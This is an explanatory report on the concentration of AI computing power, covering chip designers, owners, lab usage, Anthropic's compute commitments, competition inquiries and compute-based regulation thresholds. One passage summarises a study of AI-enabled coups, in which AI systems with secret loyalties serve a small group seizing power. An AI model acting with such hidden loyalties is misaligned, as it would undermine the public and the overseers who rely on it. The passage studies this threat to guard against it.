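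Researchers' choice of chips has changed less than chip sales have. Air Street Press' *State of AI Report Compute Index 2026* (2026), which counts the chips named in AI research papers, still describes Nvidia as the default. A few companies use most of the world's TPUs, so Nvidia's lead among ordinary researchers is probably larger than its share of computing power suggests.

### Owners

Epoch AI estimates that Google, Microsoft, Amazon, Meta and Oracle owned 71% of the world's AI computing power at the end of 2025, up from 63% in early 2024. Other published versions of the estimate are lower. Epoch AI's newsletter reported a rise from about 60% to about two-thirds, and Network World's *Google owns the most AI compute, and it built it its way* (2026) put the latest share at more than 60%. The rise is not much larger than the differences between versions.

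Google owns the most AI computing power, about 5 million H100-equivalents or a quarter of the world total, according to Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Owners Explorer* (2026). TPUs provide three-quarters of Google's computing power. Its Nvidia GPUs alone would give it about 6% of the world total, roughly half Meta's share.

The index for owners requires some guesswork because the published shares do not cover every owner. In the table, Meta's 12% comes from Epoch AI's estimate of 2.3 million H100-equivalents. That leaves 34% for Microsoft, Amazon and Oracle, which the table splits roughly, based on Epoch AI's estimates that Microsoft accounted for about 21% of Nvidia's data-centre revenue in 2025 and Oracle for 7% or 8%.

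| Owner | Share of world computing power | Share squared |
|---|---|---|
| Google | 25% | 625 |
| Microsoft | about 16% | 256 |
| Amazon | about 13% | 169 |
| Meta | 12% | 144 |
| Oracle | about 5% | 25 |
| CoreWeave | 4% | 16 |
| xAI (now part of SpaceX) | 3% | 9 |
| Chinese companies and all others | 22% | 0 to 88 |
| Total | 100% | 1,244 to 1,332 |

The lower total treats the last 22% as belonging to very small owners. The higher total assumes that each owner in that group is as large as CoreWeave, which Epoch AI thinks is probably the sixth-largest owner. An equal split among Microsoft, Amazon and Oracle would lower the total by only 65 points. Google's share matters more, because Epoch AI's 90% range for Google's fleet, 4.25 million to 5.85 million H100-equivalents, would move the total by about 200 points either way.

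Ownership is much less concentrated than design, even though 71% is larger than 65%, because five companies share the 71%. An index near 1,300 corresponds to about eight equal owners.

Custom chips have made ownership more concentrated. The five hyperscalers own about 60% of the computing power of Nvidia chips, and the concentration index for owners of those chips is roughly 930, not counting the smallest owners. Including the TPUs and Trainium chips that Google and Amazon designed for themselves raises both figures. Epoch AI leaves out Microsoft's and Meta's own accelerators, but both companies have made far fewer chips than Google and Amazon.

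This may change as Google sells more TPUs to outsiders. The 400,000 Ironwood chips in Anthropic's first purchase equal about 920,000 H100-equivalents, slightly more than CoreWeave owned at the end of 2025. In September 2026, Broadcom's chief executive, Hock Tan, said that OpenAI and Anthropic were becoming hyperscalers themselves (Millward, 2026, *Broadcom Q3 Results*).

Chip ownership is also becoming harder to determine, now that outside investors hold legal title to some of the TPUs that Anthropic leases. Epoch AI's *AI Chip Owners* informally assigns chips to the company that controls them, but it counts chips that a cloud company rents to a lab as the cloud company's.

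### Users

OpenAI and Anthropic owned almost none of the chips they used in 2025, while Google and Meta used many of theirs for advertising and other products, and Google rented some to other companies. Ownership is therefore a poor guide to which labs have the most computing power. Epoch AI's *Frontier labs don't use most AI compute (yet)* (You, 2026) estimated that OpenAI used 10% to 15% of the world's working AI chips at the end of 2025, and that the five developers with the most computing power together used less than half.

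Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Users explorer* (2026) gave more detailed figures in September. The last column of the table is based on the assumption that 16 million H100-equivalents were running worldwide.

| Developer, end of 2025 | H100-equivalents | 90% range | Share of world total |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | 1.74 million | 1.25–2.19 million | 11% |
| Google DeepMind | 1.58 million | 1.01–2.55 million | 10% |
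| Anthropic | 1.19 million | 0.84–1.72 million | 7% |
| Meta Superintelligence Labs | 1.00 million | 0.61–1.64 million | 6% |
| SpaceXAI (formerly xAI) | 0.62 million | 0.55–0.70 million | 4% |

These five used 38% of the total, or 6.1 million H100-equivalents. The other 62% included systems that choose advertisements and social media posts, smaller language-model developers, companies that run freely available models, and work on images, biology and robotics. A concentration index would be mostly guesswork because so many users are unknown, but the squares of the five known shares add up to only about 325.

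The 38% depends on how many chips were running. Designers had sold about 20 million H100-equivalents by the end of 2025, but new chips take time to reach a data centre and start running. By You's estimate, about 16 million were in operation if this takes three months, and about 12 million if it takes six. With the six-month delay, the five developers' share would be 51%. Tan also considers this delay when he forecasts Broadcom's sales. According to Millward, Tan said that Broadcom could ship "significantly more" but was unsure whether customers would install the chips in time.

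The estimate for OpenAI is the most reliable because the company disclosed its data centres' power, 1.9 gigawatts at the end of 2025. Including its share of the power used by the server and other equipment, an H100 draws about 1,450 watts. A GPU in Nvidia's GB200 system draws about 2,090 watts and does the work of 2.5 H100s. So 1.9 gigawatts could power 1.3 million H100-equivalents if OpenAI used only H100s, or 2.3 million if it used only GB200s. Epoch AI assumes that OpenAI's mix of GPUs followed Nvidia's overall sales, which gives 1.74 million. As a check, it divided OpenAI's reported spending of $16.3 billion on cloud computing by typical rental prices and got 1.64 million.

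Anthropic's figure is weaker, since it relies on a memo in which OpenAI told its investors that Anthropic had 1.4 gigawatts. DeepMind's requires the most guesswork. Epoch AI starts with Google's 5 million H100-equivalents and assumes that 69% were running, or about 3.4 million. Google has said that its cloud business uses about half of its AI computing power, but it has not published the share of either half that DeepMind's models use. Epoch AI assumes they took up 35% of the cloud half and 57% of the other half, which averages 46% and gives 1.58 million.

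The estimates also treat cloud sales of models differently. Anthropic's total includes the chips that Amazon and Google use to run its models for their own customers, because Anthropic pays for them. OpenAI's total probably leaves out the chips that Microsoft used in the same way, and including them could raise it by up to a quarter.

Rental can shift computing power between labs without changing who owns it. In May 2026 Anthropic agreed to pay SpaceX $15 billion a year to rent all of Colossus 1, a data centre in Memphis with about 280,000 H100-equivalents, and part of its successor. Much of that capacity had belonged to SpaceX's own lab, which competes with Anthropic. Google, the largest owner of computing power, has also agreed to rent 110,000 GPUs from SpaceX.

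### Manufacturers

Custom chips have not reduced the industry's dependence on TSMC. Huawei is the main exception among large designers, because American export controls bar it from using TSMC.

If TSMC made all the chips in Voronoi's sales figures except Huawei's, it made 97% of the computing power sold in the last quarter of 2025. The index for manufacturers would then be about 9,430, close to the maximum of 10,000. It would be the same if Google and Amazon had bought Nvidia's GPUs instead of designing their own chips. It would fall only if companies ordered chips from a different foundry, such as Intel.

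### The United States and China

Epoch AI estimates that Chinese companies owned just over 5% of the world's AI computing power at the end of 2025, less than any one of the top American hyperscalers. Their share had fallen over time. After the United States tightened controls on Nvidia's exports, Huawei became their largest source of new computing power, at least by advertised speed.

This figure leaves out smuggled chips. Epoch AI estimates that 300,000 to 1.6 million H100-equivalents were smuggled into mainland China in 2024 and 2025, compared with about 400,000 from Nvidia's official sales since 2022. Adding the smuggled chips would raise China's share to between 7% and 13%. Even at the highest estimate, Chinese companies together would have little more than half as much computing power as Google.

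Bogaart, Mantell and Stewart (2026), in *The Epoch Brief*, give a newer estimate based on where chips end up. They report that 72% of global computing power since 2022 has gone to the United States and about 10% to China. These shares are not directly comparable with shares of ownership, because American companies also build data centres abroad. Chinese companies rent chips abroad, which American rules still allowed in early 2026, and neither estimate includes that capacity in China's total.

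### Whether the largest labs will take a larger share

You's essay includes a simple illustration of how quickly use could become more concentrated. Suppose OpenAI and Anthropic together use 20% of the world's AI computing power. If they quadruple their computing power each year while the world triples its own, they grow by a third relative to everyone's total. Their share after t years is

20% × (4/3)^t

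which gives 27% after one year, 36% after two and 47% after three. The share doubles when (4/3)^t = 2, after ln 2 ÷ ln(4/3) = 2.4 years. After five years it is 84%.

The starting point is reasonable, since the September estimates give the two labs about 18%. Josh You's *Anthropic’s compute spending is increasing by 4x per year* provides newer figures for testing the growth rates. Anthropic spent nearly $10 billion on computing in the third quarter of 2026. Its spending is growing fourfold a year, and OpenAI's threefold. If a dollar kept buying the same amount of computing power, the two labs' combined total would grow about 3.4-fold in a year.

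Emberson's *Global AI computing capacity is doubling every 7 months* reports that world capacity has grown about 3.3 times a year since 2022. That average includes a surge in 2023, but Bogaart and colleagues report that the computing power added each quarter now grows about 2.5 times a year. Adding four quarters of sales at that pace to the 20 million H100-equivalents sold by the end of 2025 gives about 53 million, or 2.65 times as much. The two labs would then grow about 29% faster than the world, close to You's assumption.

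The result depends heavily on how much computing power a dollar buys. You writes that AI chips have historically offered about 30% more computing power per dollar each year. If the labs received all of that improvement, their computing power would grow 67% faster than the world's, and their share would double in about 16 months. But he notes that rental prices rose by about 30% in early 2026. If the labs had to pay that increase on everything they used, their share would not grow, though long contracts protect them from some of the increase.

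The labs' computing power cannot grow faster than the world's indefinitely. In You's example, the labs would need 112% of all computing power after six years. Well before that, they could keep growing fourfold a year only if the whole industry grew faster. He estimates that spending on AI chips and data centres would then have to more than double every year, from perhaps $1 trillion in 2027, which he thinks would be feasible only if AI greatly accelerated economic growth. Otherwise the labs' growth would have to slow to the rate at which the industry can add chips.

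## The argument that a few firms decide who can train large models

Critics argue that a few companies can decide who competes in advanced AI, because only they own clusters large enough to train a frontier model. These companies also build rival models and hold shares in their customers. During a shortage, they choose whose orders to fill, and a lab that has to wait falls behind however good its research is.

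People disagree about whether the owner of a large cluster would gain by turning a rival away, and about how much a developer can do without the largest clusters. Few dispute how large the clusters are or how few owners they have.

### What a frontier run requires

A training run of 5 × 10²⁶ FLOP would take about 19 million chip-days on H100s running at 30% of their peak of about 10¹⁵ operations a second. To finish in 90 days, a lab would need about 214,000 H100s, roughly a quarter of what CoreWeave had at the end of 2025. A university with 1,000 H100s would need 53 years.

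Labs also need chips for experiments, many of which fail. Downing (2026) reports in *Anthropic's IPO filing shows most of its compute goes to R&D* that Anthropic spent $8.9 billion on computing in the first half of 2026, mostly for research and development, with less than a third going to serving customers. A newcomer would need similar sums before it had anything to sell.

It would also have to commit money early. Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, said in December 2025 that the company has to arrange capacity years before it knows what that capacity will earn. Too little capacity would send customers to competitors, and too much could leave Anthropic unable to pay. EconoTimes' *Anthropic’s $900.9 Billion Compute Commitments Stretch to 2045* (2026) reports that he plans around a low forecast, near the 10th percentile of possible growth. Anthropic can survive a wrong forecast better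 than most. It had $131.9 billion in cash and short-term investments at the end of September, and its share sale in November raised a record $81.3 billion, according to CBS News' *Anthropic shares jump in Nasdaq trading debut after record IPO* (2026). A landlord or cloud company that builds for a start-up takes a much larger risk.

### Anthropic's suppliers

Anthropic's prospectus describes in unusual detail how a frontier lab buys computing power. The table lists some of Anthropic's largest commitments, based on filings by the company and its suppliers. The last column, from *Adding it Up* (Cape Fear Advisors, 2026), compares each commitment's yearly value with the supplier's total revenue.

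| Supplier | Commitment | Period | Yearly value as a share of supplier's revenue |
|---|---|---|---|
| Google (cloud) | at least $121.3 billion | April 2026 to July 2033 | 4.1% |
| Amazon | at least $110.0 billion | May 2026 to April 2036 | 1.5% |
| Microsoft | at least $44.9 billion | November 2026 to mid-2033 | 2.1% |
| SpaceX | up to $120.5 billion | into 2029 | 63% |
| Broadcom (TPU leases) | $125.2 billion | five years | 39% |
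| Akamai | about $11.6 billion | seven years | 39% |

Google, Amazon and Microsoft could lose Anthropic's payments without much harm to their revenue, while Anthropic would struggle to replace their capacity. Losing Anthropic's payments would hurt SpaceX, Broadcom and Akamai far more.

Anthropic owes the three large cloud providers their minimum payments even if it leaves the capacity idle. *Who Anthropic Pays, and Who Pays Anthropic* (Zinner, 2026) explains that Anthropic can end the contracts only if the supplier commits a serious breach and fails to fix it, although it can also cancel capacity that Microsoft has not delivered. *Anthropic swings to $567m Q3 operating loss on $5bn of short-term compute* (Rijo, 2026) reports that the minimum owed to Google rose by almost $7 billion in the week between the first filing and its amendment.

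The SpaceX contracts are more precarious, because SpaceX is a direct rival and either side can cancel on 90 days' notice from early 2027. Anthropic expected to receive the last of the agreed Nvidia-based capacity in December 2026. It will then owe SpaceX about $3.1 billion a month, or $37 billion a year. Sean (2026) calculates in *Anthropic's IPO filing locks in $276B for three clouds* that the minimums for Google, Amazon and Microsoft together average about $34 billion a year, so Anthropic's largest single bill will be from SpaceX.

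If SpaceX gave notice as soon as it could, Anthropic would lose all this capacity by the end of May 2027. *Anthropic, Amended* (Cape Fear Advisors, 2026) points out that much of the capacity Anthropic has ordered for later depends on other companies' financing, buildings or permits. For example, $34.9 billion of its commitment to the cloud company Lambda ends if Lambda cannot secure a building. But SpaceX has reason to continue, because one unnamed customer, which Bloomberg has identified as Anthropic, provided 34.5% of its third-quarter revenue.

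Anthropic warned investors that Amazon, Google and Microsoft could "prioritize their own compute needs" over Anthropic's, and could "gain insight" into its business and use this to compete with it (Forlini, 2026, *Anthropic plans to spend up to $567 billion on compute*). For example, a cloud company that receives an order for a very large connected cluster, with a delivery date, can guess roughly when the customer will train its next model and how big the model will be. Companies have to include many risks in a prospectus, so the warning is not evidence that any supplier has done either.

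### Shares and conditional money

Google and Amazon also finance Anthropic, and some of their money depends on computing agreements. In spring 2026 Google bought about $10 billion of shares and promised up to $20 billion more, subject to revenue targets and conditions in other companies' computing agreements with Anthropic. Google can postpone the part tied to revenue. Amazon bought $5 billion of shares and offered up to $15 billion more, in $5 billion steps, as Anthropic reaches milestones for computing capacity under their commercial agreements.

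The shares give these suppliers little formal control. Anthropic's *Amendment No. 2 to Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026) describes a class of nonvoting stock held mainly by "strategic business partners." Anthropic's founders hold 50.1% of the general voting power, and an independent trust elects most of the board. Amazon's stake is capped at 12%, a little below Google's limit, though each company can waive its own cap. Any influence the suppliers have over Anthropic is more likely to come from deliveries and credit than from votes.

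OpenAI has had a similar relationship with Microsoft, its largest computing supplier and also a shareholder. According to *Anthropic, Adding It Up*, by Cape Fear Advisors, about 81% of OpenAI's cost of revenue went to Microsoft. Microsoft was OpenAI's exclusive cloud provider until January 2025, when it agreed to let OpenAI use others if Microsoft declined to supply the capacity. OpenAI has since signed very large contracts with other suppliers, so starting with one did not prevent it from adding more.

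### Why the totals range from $542 billion to $901 billion

News reports have given very different totals for what Anthropic has promised to spend, partly because they include different kinds of commitment.

| Reported total | What it includes |
|---|---|
| $542–567 billion | $417 billion of commitments, plus an estimated $125–150 billion for TPUs from 2028 to 2031 |
| Up to $750 billion | At least $475 billion of cloud purchases, plus chip leases |
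| $895.4 billion | Purchase and lease commitments in the November 2 amendment |
| $900.9 billion | The same measure in the November 10 amendment |

Forlini's article, the source of the lowest total, describes the $417 billion as a deal signed on December 31, 2025. That date must be wrong, because Anthropic signed most of its commitments in 2026. At the end of 2025 it had about $54.6 billion of purchase commitments and $50.2 billion of leases that had not yet started, according to *Anthropic's IPO Filing Puts $482 Million of Capex Next to $321.4 Billion* (Global Data Center Hub, 2026).

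*Anthropic's S-1 makes clear it's on the hook for billions in compute* (Kahn, 2026) gives the $750 billion total. It matches the sum of $475 billion for cloud services, $125.2 billion for the Broadcom leases and $150 billion for the future TPUs. Parekh had reported the same total from an earlier draft, which also included up to $150 billion still under negotiation. If the $750 billion is the sum of those three amounts, both of the lower totals include the TPU estimate, which Anthropic leaves out of its own total.

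The November 10 figure is therefore the best starting point. It covers signed purchases and leases, including leases that have not begun, almost all for computing and the buildings and power it needs. Anthropic expected to pay another $150 billion to $175 billion under agreements with no fixed dollar amount, according to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Discloses $895.4 Billion in Commitments, $16.96 Billion Q3 Revenue* (2026). These would bring the total to between $1.05 trillion and $1.08 trillion.

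The amount Anthropic has firmly committed to pay is smaller. In the November 2 amendment, about $213.8 billion was for agreements that could be canceled or that depended on conditions such as a supplier's financing. Subtracting this from the latest total leaves about $687 billion. Even that may be too high, because the $213.8 billion might not include the SpaceX contracts. Anthropic expected to pay only $4.3 billion of the $213.8 billion by September 2027, and it owes SpaceX alone that much in about six weeks.

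Half of the $900.9 billion is due before the end of 2030, and nearly all of the rest is due between 2031 and 2045. Anthropic owes $70.7 billion in the 12 months after September 2026, just over four times its third-quarter revenue of $17 billion.

### Anthropic leases its own data centres

Anthropic is trying to rely less on its competitors through a programme called Anthropic Direct. It leases chips itself and puts them in dedicated data centres that partners such as Fluidstack build and run. The first site opened in 2026. Anthropic secures the building and power first and commits to most of the chips later, when it knows better what it needs. Because it runs its models on TPUs, Trainium, and GPUs from Nvidia and AMD, it can wait to see which chips are cheapest, provided the site suits them.

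This independence requires longer commitments. Some contracts for power and buildings run for 20 years, four times as long as the Broadcom chip leases. Several planned sites will generate their own electricity from natural gas, and Anthropic has agreed to pay their fuel costs without a cap. A cloud company would normally spread such risks over many customers.

Anthropic also relies on its suppliers' credit. By June 2026 it had signed more than a dozen preliminary data center leases in the United States and had discussed financial support from Google for them, according to Baltimore Star's *Anthropic explores data center leases, report says*. Anthropic has since confirmed that some of its cloud providers and chip partners helped fund or guarantee the programme. Smaller labs will find it harder to lease data centers if a lab this large still needs a competitor's guarantee.

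### Universities, start-ups and countries

*The Compute Divide in Machine Learning* (Besiroglu et al., 2024) compared research by companies and universities and found that purely academic teams had become less common in fields that need the most computing power. The change was clearest for foundation models, the large general-purpose models that others adapt to particular tasks. Academics increasingly worked with models that companies had already trained. Besiroglu and colleagues worried that fewer independent researchers would be able to examine influential systems. The finding is a correlation, and computing power need not be the only cause, since companies also hire many academics and have data that universities lack.

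Start-ups can rent chips more easily than they can buy them, but short-term rental is expensive during a shortage. Anthropic had to rent this way when demand grew faster than it had planned. In the third quarter of 2026, $5 billion of its $9.9 billion computing bill was for short-term capacity, which it said cost "significantly more" than similar capacity under long contracts. Its computing bill rose from 48 to 58 cents per dollar of revenue. A start-up that cannot sign a five-year lease may have to pay short-term prices for all its computing.

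*AI Compute Sovereignty* (Hawkins, Lehdonvirta and Wu, 2025) examines which countries host AI data centres, which countries' companies run them and which countries' companies designed the chips. The study, which leaves out private and government clusters, finds that only about 30 countries host accelerators that the major public clouds rent out. Most of these countries depend on foreign cloud companies, chiefly American ones, and nearly all depend on American chips. Custom chips do little to reduce this dependence. A country that moves from Nvidia's GPUs to Google's TPUs still uses an American design, and it may end up relying on one company for both the chip and the cloud.

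### From market power to political power

*Market Concentration Implications of Foundation Models* (Vipra and Korinek, 2023) argues that the market for the most capable models tends towards natural monopoly, in which one company can serve everyone at a lower cost than several can. Developing a model costs a lot, while serving one more customer costs relatively little. If development costs $10 billion and there are 100 million customers, a single company has to recover $100 from each customer. If four companies each spend that much and split the market equally, they have to recover $400 from each customer.

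A monopolist could then favour its own products in other markets, as a cloud company might favour its own model. Vipra and Korinek want competition authorities to prevent this. They also want regulators to set minimum standards, because customers could not discipline the monopolist by leaving. They expected strong competition among less capable models. OpenAI, Google and Anthropic still compete at the frontier, so it has not become a monopoly either. Investors have paid for these companies to develop similar models separately, hoping that their own company will win, but they might stop if costs keep rising.

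*AI-Enabled Coups* (Davidson, Finnveden and Hadshar, 2025) describes a more extreme danger, that a small group could use advanced AI to seize power. People who seize power have always needed the cooperation of soldiers, officials and engineers, who can refuse. Advanced AI might do enough of their work that their refusal would not stop a coup. A small group could then use AI systems loyal to its leader, build secret loyalties into systems that a government adopts, or keep the most powerful capabilities to itself. The last route depends most directly on computing power, because a group can keep a capability to itself only if nobody else can soon build the same thing.

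Davidson and colleagues recommend that several parties share access to the most powerful systems and that outsiders check those systems for hidden loyalties. Their scenario requires AI that can replace large numbers of skilled people in government and the armed forces, so current market shares are weak evidence that it will happen. But they explain why someone might worry about a few large labs even if those labs charged low prices.

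### Competition inquiries

American authorities have studied these arrangements more than they have restricted them. In January 2025 staff of the Federal Trade Commission (FTC) published a report on Microsoft's partnership with OpenAI and Amazon's and Google's partnerships with Anthropic. They found that the partnerships could make it harder for other developers to get computing power and for OpenAI and Anthropic to switch clouds. They also found that the cloud companies could obtain sensitive information about the two developers, a risk Anthropic later described to investors. The staff did not accuse the companies of breaking the law. Press reports in 2024 described a separate Justice Department inquiry into Nvidia, which said it had received no subpoena.

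The European Commission opened investigations in November 2025 into whether Amazon's and Microsoft's cloud businesses should count as "gatekeepers" under the Digital Markets Act. It planned to finish in about a year. Gatekeepers face extra rules against favouring their own services and locking in business customers. These rules could make it easier for a lab to change clouds, but they would not increase the supply of chips or determine which customers a cloud company serves first.

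In September 2025 China's market regulator announced a preliminary finding that Nvidia had violated competition law and the conditions on its purchase of Mellanox, and said it would investigate further. Those conditions required Nvidia to keep supplying Chinese customers on fair terms, which American export controls have made difficult. The announcement came during trade talks between the two governments, so the case may be as much about bargaining as about competition.

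Merger law is poorly suited to investments that carry no voting rights. In November 2024 Britain's competition authority declined to investigate Google's partnership with Anthropic in depth, finding that Google had not gained material influence over the company. An authority that looks only for control can miss a supplier's power to delay deliveries.

### Public computing schemes

Governments can also provide researchers with computing power. The United States started a pilot of its National AI Research Resource in January 2024, with companies such as Nvidia and Microsoft donating some of the computing time. A federal task force had recommended $2.6 billion over six years for the full version, an amount that Anthropic, at its latest rate, spends on computing in about three and a half weeks.

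Britain's Isambard-AI supercomputer has 5,448 Nvidia chips, each about as fast as an H100. Together they provide less than half a percent of the computing power that Anthropic was using at the end of 2025, but researchers can use them to train small models and examine existing ones, which is much of what Besiroglu and colleagues thought universities should be able to do.

The European Union has proposed a few "gigafactories" with about 100,000 advanced chips each. If each chip did the work of 2.5 H100s, one site could complete the training run in the earlier example in under 90 days. But the run would take up the whole site, so a public operator would have to turn away hundreds of smaller users to let one developer try to train a frontier model. The operator would also probably still buy the chips from Nvidia.

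### Would an owner turn away a rival?

In practice, owners of computing power keep selling it to rivals, as Google and SpaceX do with Anthropic. An owner that refuses a rival loses the rental income, and the rival may go to another owner. Refusal therefore works best if all the large owners refuse, which none of them can count on.

Owning shares in a customer can also give a supplier a reason to keep providing it with chips. Amazon valued its stake in Anthropic at $238.7 billion in September 2026, more than twice what Anthropic has promised to spend with Amazon. If Amazon withheld chips and Anthropic's value fell by 10%, Amazon would lose about $24 billion on paper, which is more than Anthropic's minimum payments for two years.

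A shortage weakens the first of these protections, because an owner that denies chips to a rival can rent them to another customer and lose no income. Other owners may have no chips to spare. A cloud company could also hold back a rival without openly refusing it, by delivering a cluster three months late or giving its own lab the newest chips. An outsider would have trouble telling this from an ordinary delay.

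A supplier may favour some customers for competitive reasons, as a case from the market for models shows. In June 2025 Anthropic sharply cut direct access to its Claude models for Windsurf, a coding start-up that OpenAI was reportedly about to buy. Jared Kaplan, an Anthropic cofounder, told TechCrunch that it would be "odd for us to be selling Claude to OpenAI" and also mentioned limited computing capacity. Windsurf could still offer Claude through other suppliers, at a higher price. There is no comparably clear public case of a hyperscaler denying chips to a frontier lab.

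The largest labs protect themselves by using several kinds of chip. Anthropic has written software that assigns each job to Trainium, TPUs, Nvidia's GPUs or AMD's, so it can move some work elsewhere if one supplier fails it. The software took years and a large investment to build, and it strengthens Anthropic's bargaining position with its suppliers. A newcomer would have to build similar software before it could bargain in the same way.

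These cases suggest that the owners have much less power over an established lab than over a new one. OpenAI and Anthropic have several suppliers, some of which depend heavily on them, while a start-up with one cloud contract has neither advantage.

### A frontier model and a useful one

A developer can train a useful model with far less computing power than a frontier lab needs. In December 2024 DeepSeek released DeepSeek-V3, which performed close to the best models then available. According to its technical report, the complete training run took 2.8 million GPU-hours on a version of Nvidia's Hopper chip made for the Chinese market. A university with 1,000 such chips could have done the run in about four months. Renting the chips at $2 an hour would have cost $5.6 million, excluding salaries, earlier research and failed experiments.

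Better methods keep lowering the cost of reaching a given level of performance. *Algorithmic progress in language models* (Ho and colleagues, 2024) estimated that the computing power needed halved about every eight months between 2012 and 2023. *The rising costs of training frontier AI models* (Cottier and colleagues, 2024) found that the cost of the largest training runs had grown by a factor of 2.4 a year. The table applies both rates to a run that costs $1 billion today and ignores changes in chip prices.

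| Years from now | Cost of matching today's model | Cost of a new frontier run |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | $1 billion | $1 billion |
| 1 | $354 million | $2.4 billion |
| 2 | $125 million | $5.8 billion |
| 3 | $44 million | $13.8 billion |

After three years, many companies and some universities could afford to match today's model, but fewer than today could afford a frontier run. The estimate of eight months is uncertain, and at 14 months, the slow end of Ho and colleagues' range, matching today's model would still cost about $168 million after three years. The leading labs also use the better methods, so efficiency helps a follower reach an old target but doesn't necessarily bring it closer to the leaders.

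Distillation, in which a developer trains a weaker model to imitate a stronger model's answers, lowers the cost much further. In *s1*, Muennighoff and colleagues (2025) trained an open model from Alibaba on 1,000 questions with worked answers from Google's Gemini. Training took 26 minutes on 16 H100s, about seven chip-hours, and the resulting model beat an early OpenAI reasoning model on some competition mathematics. But the researchers relied on two models that Alibaba and Google had already paid to train. Distillation spreads existing abilities, and a lab can hinder it by limiting access to its model or hiding the model's reasoning.

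Many developers do not need to train a model, because they can download one with published weights, known as an open-weight model. Epoch AI estimated in late 2025 that the best open-weight models trailed the best closed models by about three months on average. A hospital or software company that can wait three months is therefore hard to exclude from AI, as long as it can find enough chips to run the model. But a lab that sells the best available coding model may lose its customers during a three-month delay.

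Open-weight models give far more people a capable model to use and adapt, but they still come mostly from companies that have wealthy backers or, like Alibaba and Meta, large clusters of their own. The supply therefore depends on a few companies, which could stop publishing their weights once the models became valuable enough to keep private.

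## The argument that concentrated supply makes oversight possible

The concentration that critics fear may also make advanced AI easier to regulate, because a government would need to watch only a few companies and their suppliers. *Computing Power and the Governance of Artificial Intelligence* (Sastry, Heim and colleagues, 2024) gives the fullest version of this argument. Its 19 authors include researchers from OpenAI, universities and policy institutes, and they disagree about which controls would be desirable.

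Proponents of this argument compare computing power with data, algorithms and skilled people, which a developer also needs. Once someone publishes a data set or an algorithm, anyone can copy it at almost no cost. The American government tried to restrict the RSA encryption algorithm in the 1970s and failed. A chip is a physical object, and nobody else can use its capacity while one person is using it.

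### Four properties of computing power

Large-scale computing is detectable because a frontier developer needs thousands of advanced chips close together, with a great deal of electricity and cooling. Sastry and colleagues cite an estimate that only about 140 data centres in the world had more than 100 megawatts of power capacity in 2023. A regulator can find sites of that size from building permits, power connections and satellite images, and so learn who could train a large model before they train one.

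Computing power is also excludable, meaning whoever holds a chip can stop others from using it. Many developers rent their chips, so a government can halt a project by ordering a cloud company to disconnect it. The government has no comparable way to recall a model whose weights thousands of people have downloaded.

Computing power can also be measured, because officials can count chips and look up their speeds. Legislators can therefore write a limit as a number of operations, and inspectors can check it, which they could not do for the skill of a research team.

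Finally, the supply is concentrated. When Sastry and colleagues wrote, Nvidia had more than 90% of the market for data-centre GPUs, TSMC made most advanced AI chips, and only ASML made the lithography machines that TSMC needed. A rule that binds these companies therefore affects nearly every advanced accelerator. Developers cannot easily avoid it by switching suppliers, because a new supplier would take years to build. Custom chips have since reduced Nvidia's share of AI chip design, but the industry still depends on TSMC and ASML.

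Sastry and colleagues think governments could use these properties to see who is developing advanced AI, influence who gets chips, and enforce rules. Their proposals include an international register of AI chips, computing time for beneficial projects, and limits built into the hardware. They want governments to monitor training as well as use, because running a finished model takes far fewer chips than training it. A thief who copies the weights can run the model on machines that nobody will notice, and a single copy might be enough to design a dangerous virus. Governments already control some chemicals and nuclear materials at the source for similar reasons.

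These powers are open to abuse. An official who decides who gets chips can favour a friendly company, and a leaked report on a cluster would reveal its owner's plans to competitors. Sastry and colleagues list the centralisation of power among the main risks. They recommend that controls cover only industrial-scale computing, with legal safeguards and regular reviews. This would exempt most universities and small companies but do less to stop a government from misusing its power over the largest labs.

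### How many chips it takes to reach a threshold

A training threshold is a number of operations above which a developer takes on legal duties. A regulator who knows how many chips a developer has can estimate how soon it could reach the threshold:

total operations = number of chips × peak operations per second × utilisation × seconds

An Ironwood TPU has a peak of 4.6 × 10¹⁵ operations a second with 8-bit numbers. In 90 days, or about 7.8 million seconds, at a utilisation of 40% of that peak, one chip does

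4.6 × 10¹⁵ × 0.4 × 7.8 × 10⁶ ≈ 1.4 × 10²² operations

About 7,000 chips would therefore reach 10²⁶ FLOP, the threshold in California's law, and about 700 would reach the European Union's threshold of 10²⁵. Ironwood is half as fast with 16-bit numbers, which developers often use for the more sensitive parts of training. A run using only 16-bit numbers would need about 14,000 chips to reach 10²⁶ in the same time.

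Anthropic's first large TPU agreement covered up to a million Ironwood chips. If all of them could work on one training run, they would reach the threshold of 10²⁶ operations in about 15 hours with 8-bit numbers, or 30 hours with 16-bit numbers. A regulator can tell from the seller's records, without precise measurements, that such a customer can cross the threshold.

A developer who only just crosses the threshold is harder to spot. Google can join 9,216 Ironwood chips in one network, more than the 7,000 required. At $1.60 an hour each, renting 7,000 chips for 90 days would cost about $24 million. Anthropic expected its million TPUs to need well over a gigawatt, so 7,000 might need about 10 megawatts, a tenth of the power of the sites in the 2023 estimate. A regulator who looked only for enormous data centres would miss such a developer.

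A developer can also calculate the total from the model itself. For each token it reads in training, a model does about six operations per weight in use: two to make a prediction and four to work out how to adjust the weights. DeepSeek-V3 used 37 billion weights for each of 14.8 trillion tokens, which comes to

6 × 37 × 10⁹ × 14.8 × 10¹² ≈ 3.3 × 10²⁴ operations

The 2.8 million GPU-hours that DeepSeek reported give the same total if its chips reached about a third of their 16-bit peak speed. A regulator could use this comparison to catch a developer who understated one of the figures. The European Commission's 2025 guidelines accept either method. A developer cannot stay below the threshold by using slower arithmetic, because that makes a run longer without changing the number of operations the model requires.

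### Who reports what, and to whom

| Rule | Who reports | What they report, and to whom | Status in December 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act, above 10²⁵ FLOP | Model developer | Notifies the European Commission within two weeks, and later reports serious incidents | In force; the Commission has been able to impose fines since August 2026 |
| California's SB 53, above 10²⁶ FLOP | Model developer | Reports critical safety incidents to the state's emergency office, normally within 15 days | In force since January 2026 |
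| New York's RAISE Act, above 10²⁶ FLOP | Large model developer | Reports safety incidents to the state within 72 hours | Takes effect in January 2027 |
| US order on large clusters | Cluster owner | Location and total computing power, to the Commerce Department | Revoked in January 2025 |
| US identity checks for cloud customers | Cloud provider | Identities of foreign customers and their large training runs, to the Commerce Department | Proposed in January 2024 |
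| US chip export controls | Exporter | Applies to the Commerce Department for a licence, naming the buyer and the use | In force since 2022, with many changes |
| US remote-access rule | Chip supplier | Applies for a licence if a data centre serves Chinese companies on a large scale | In force since November 19, 2026 |

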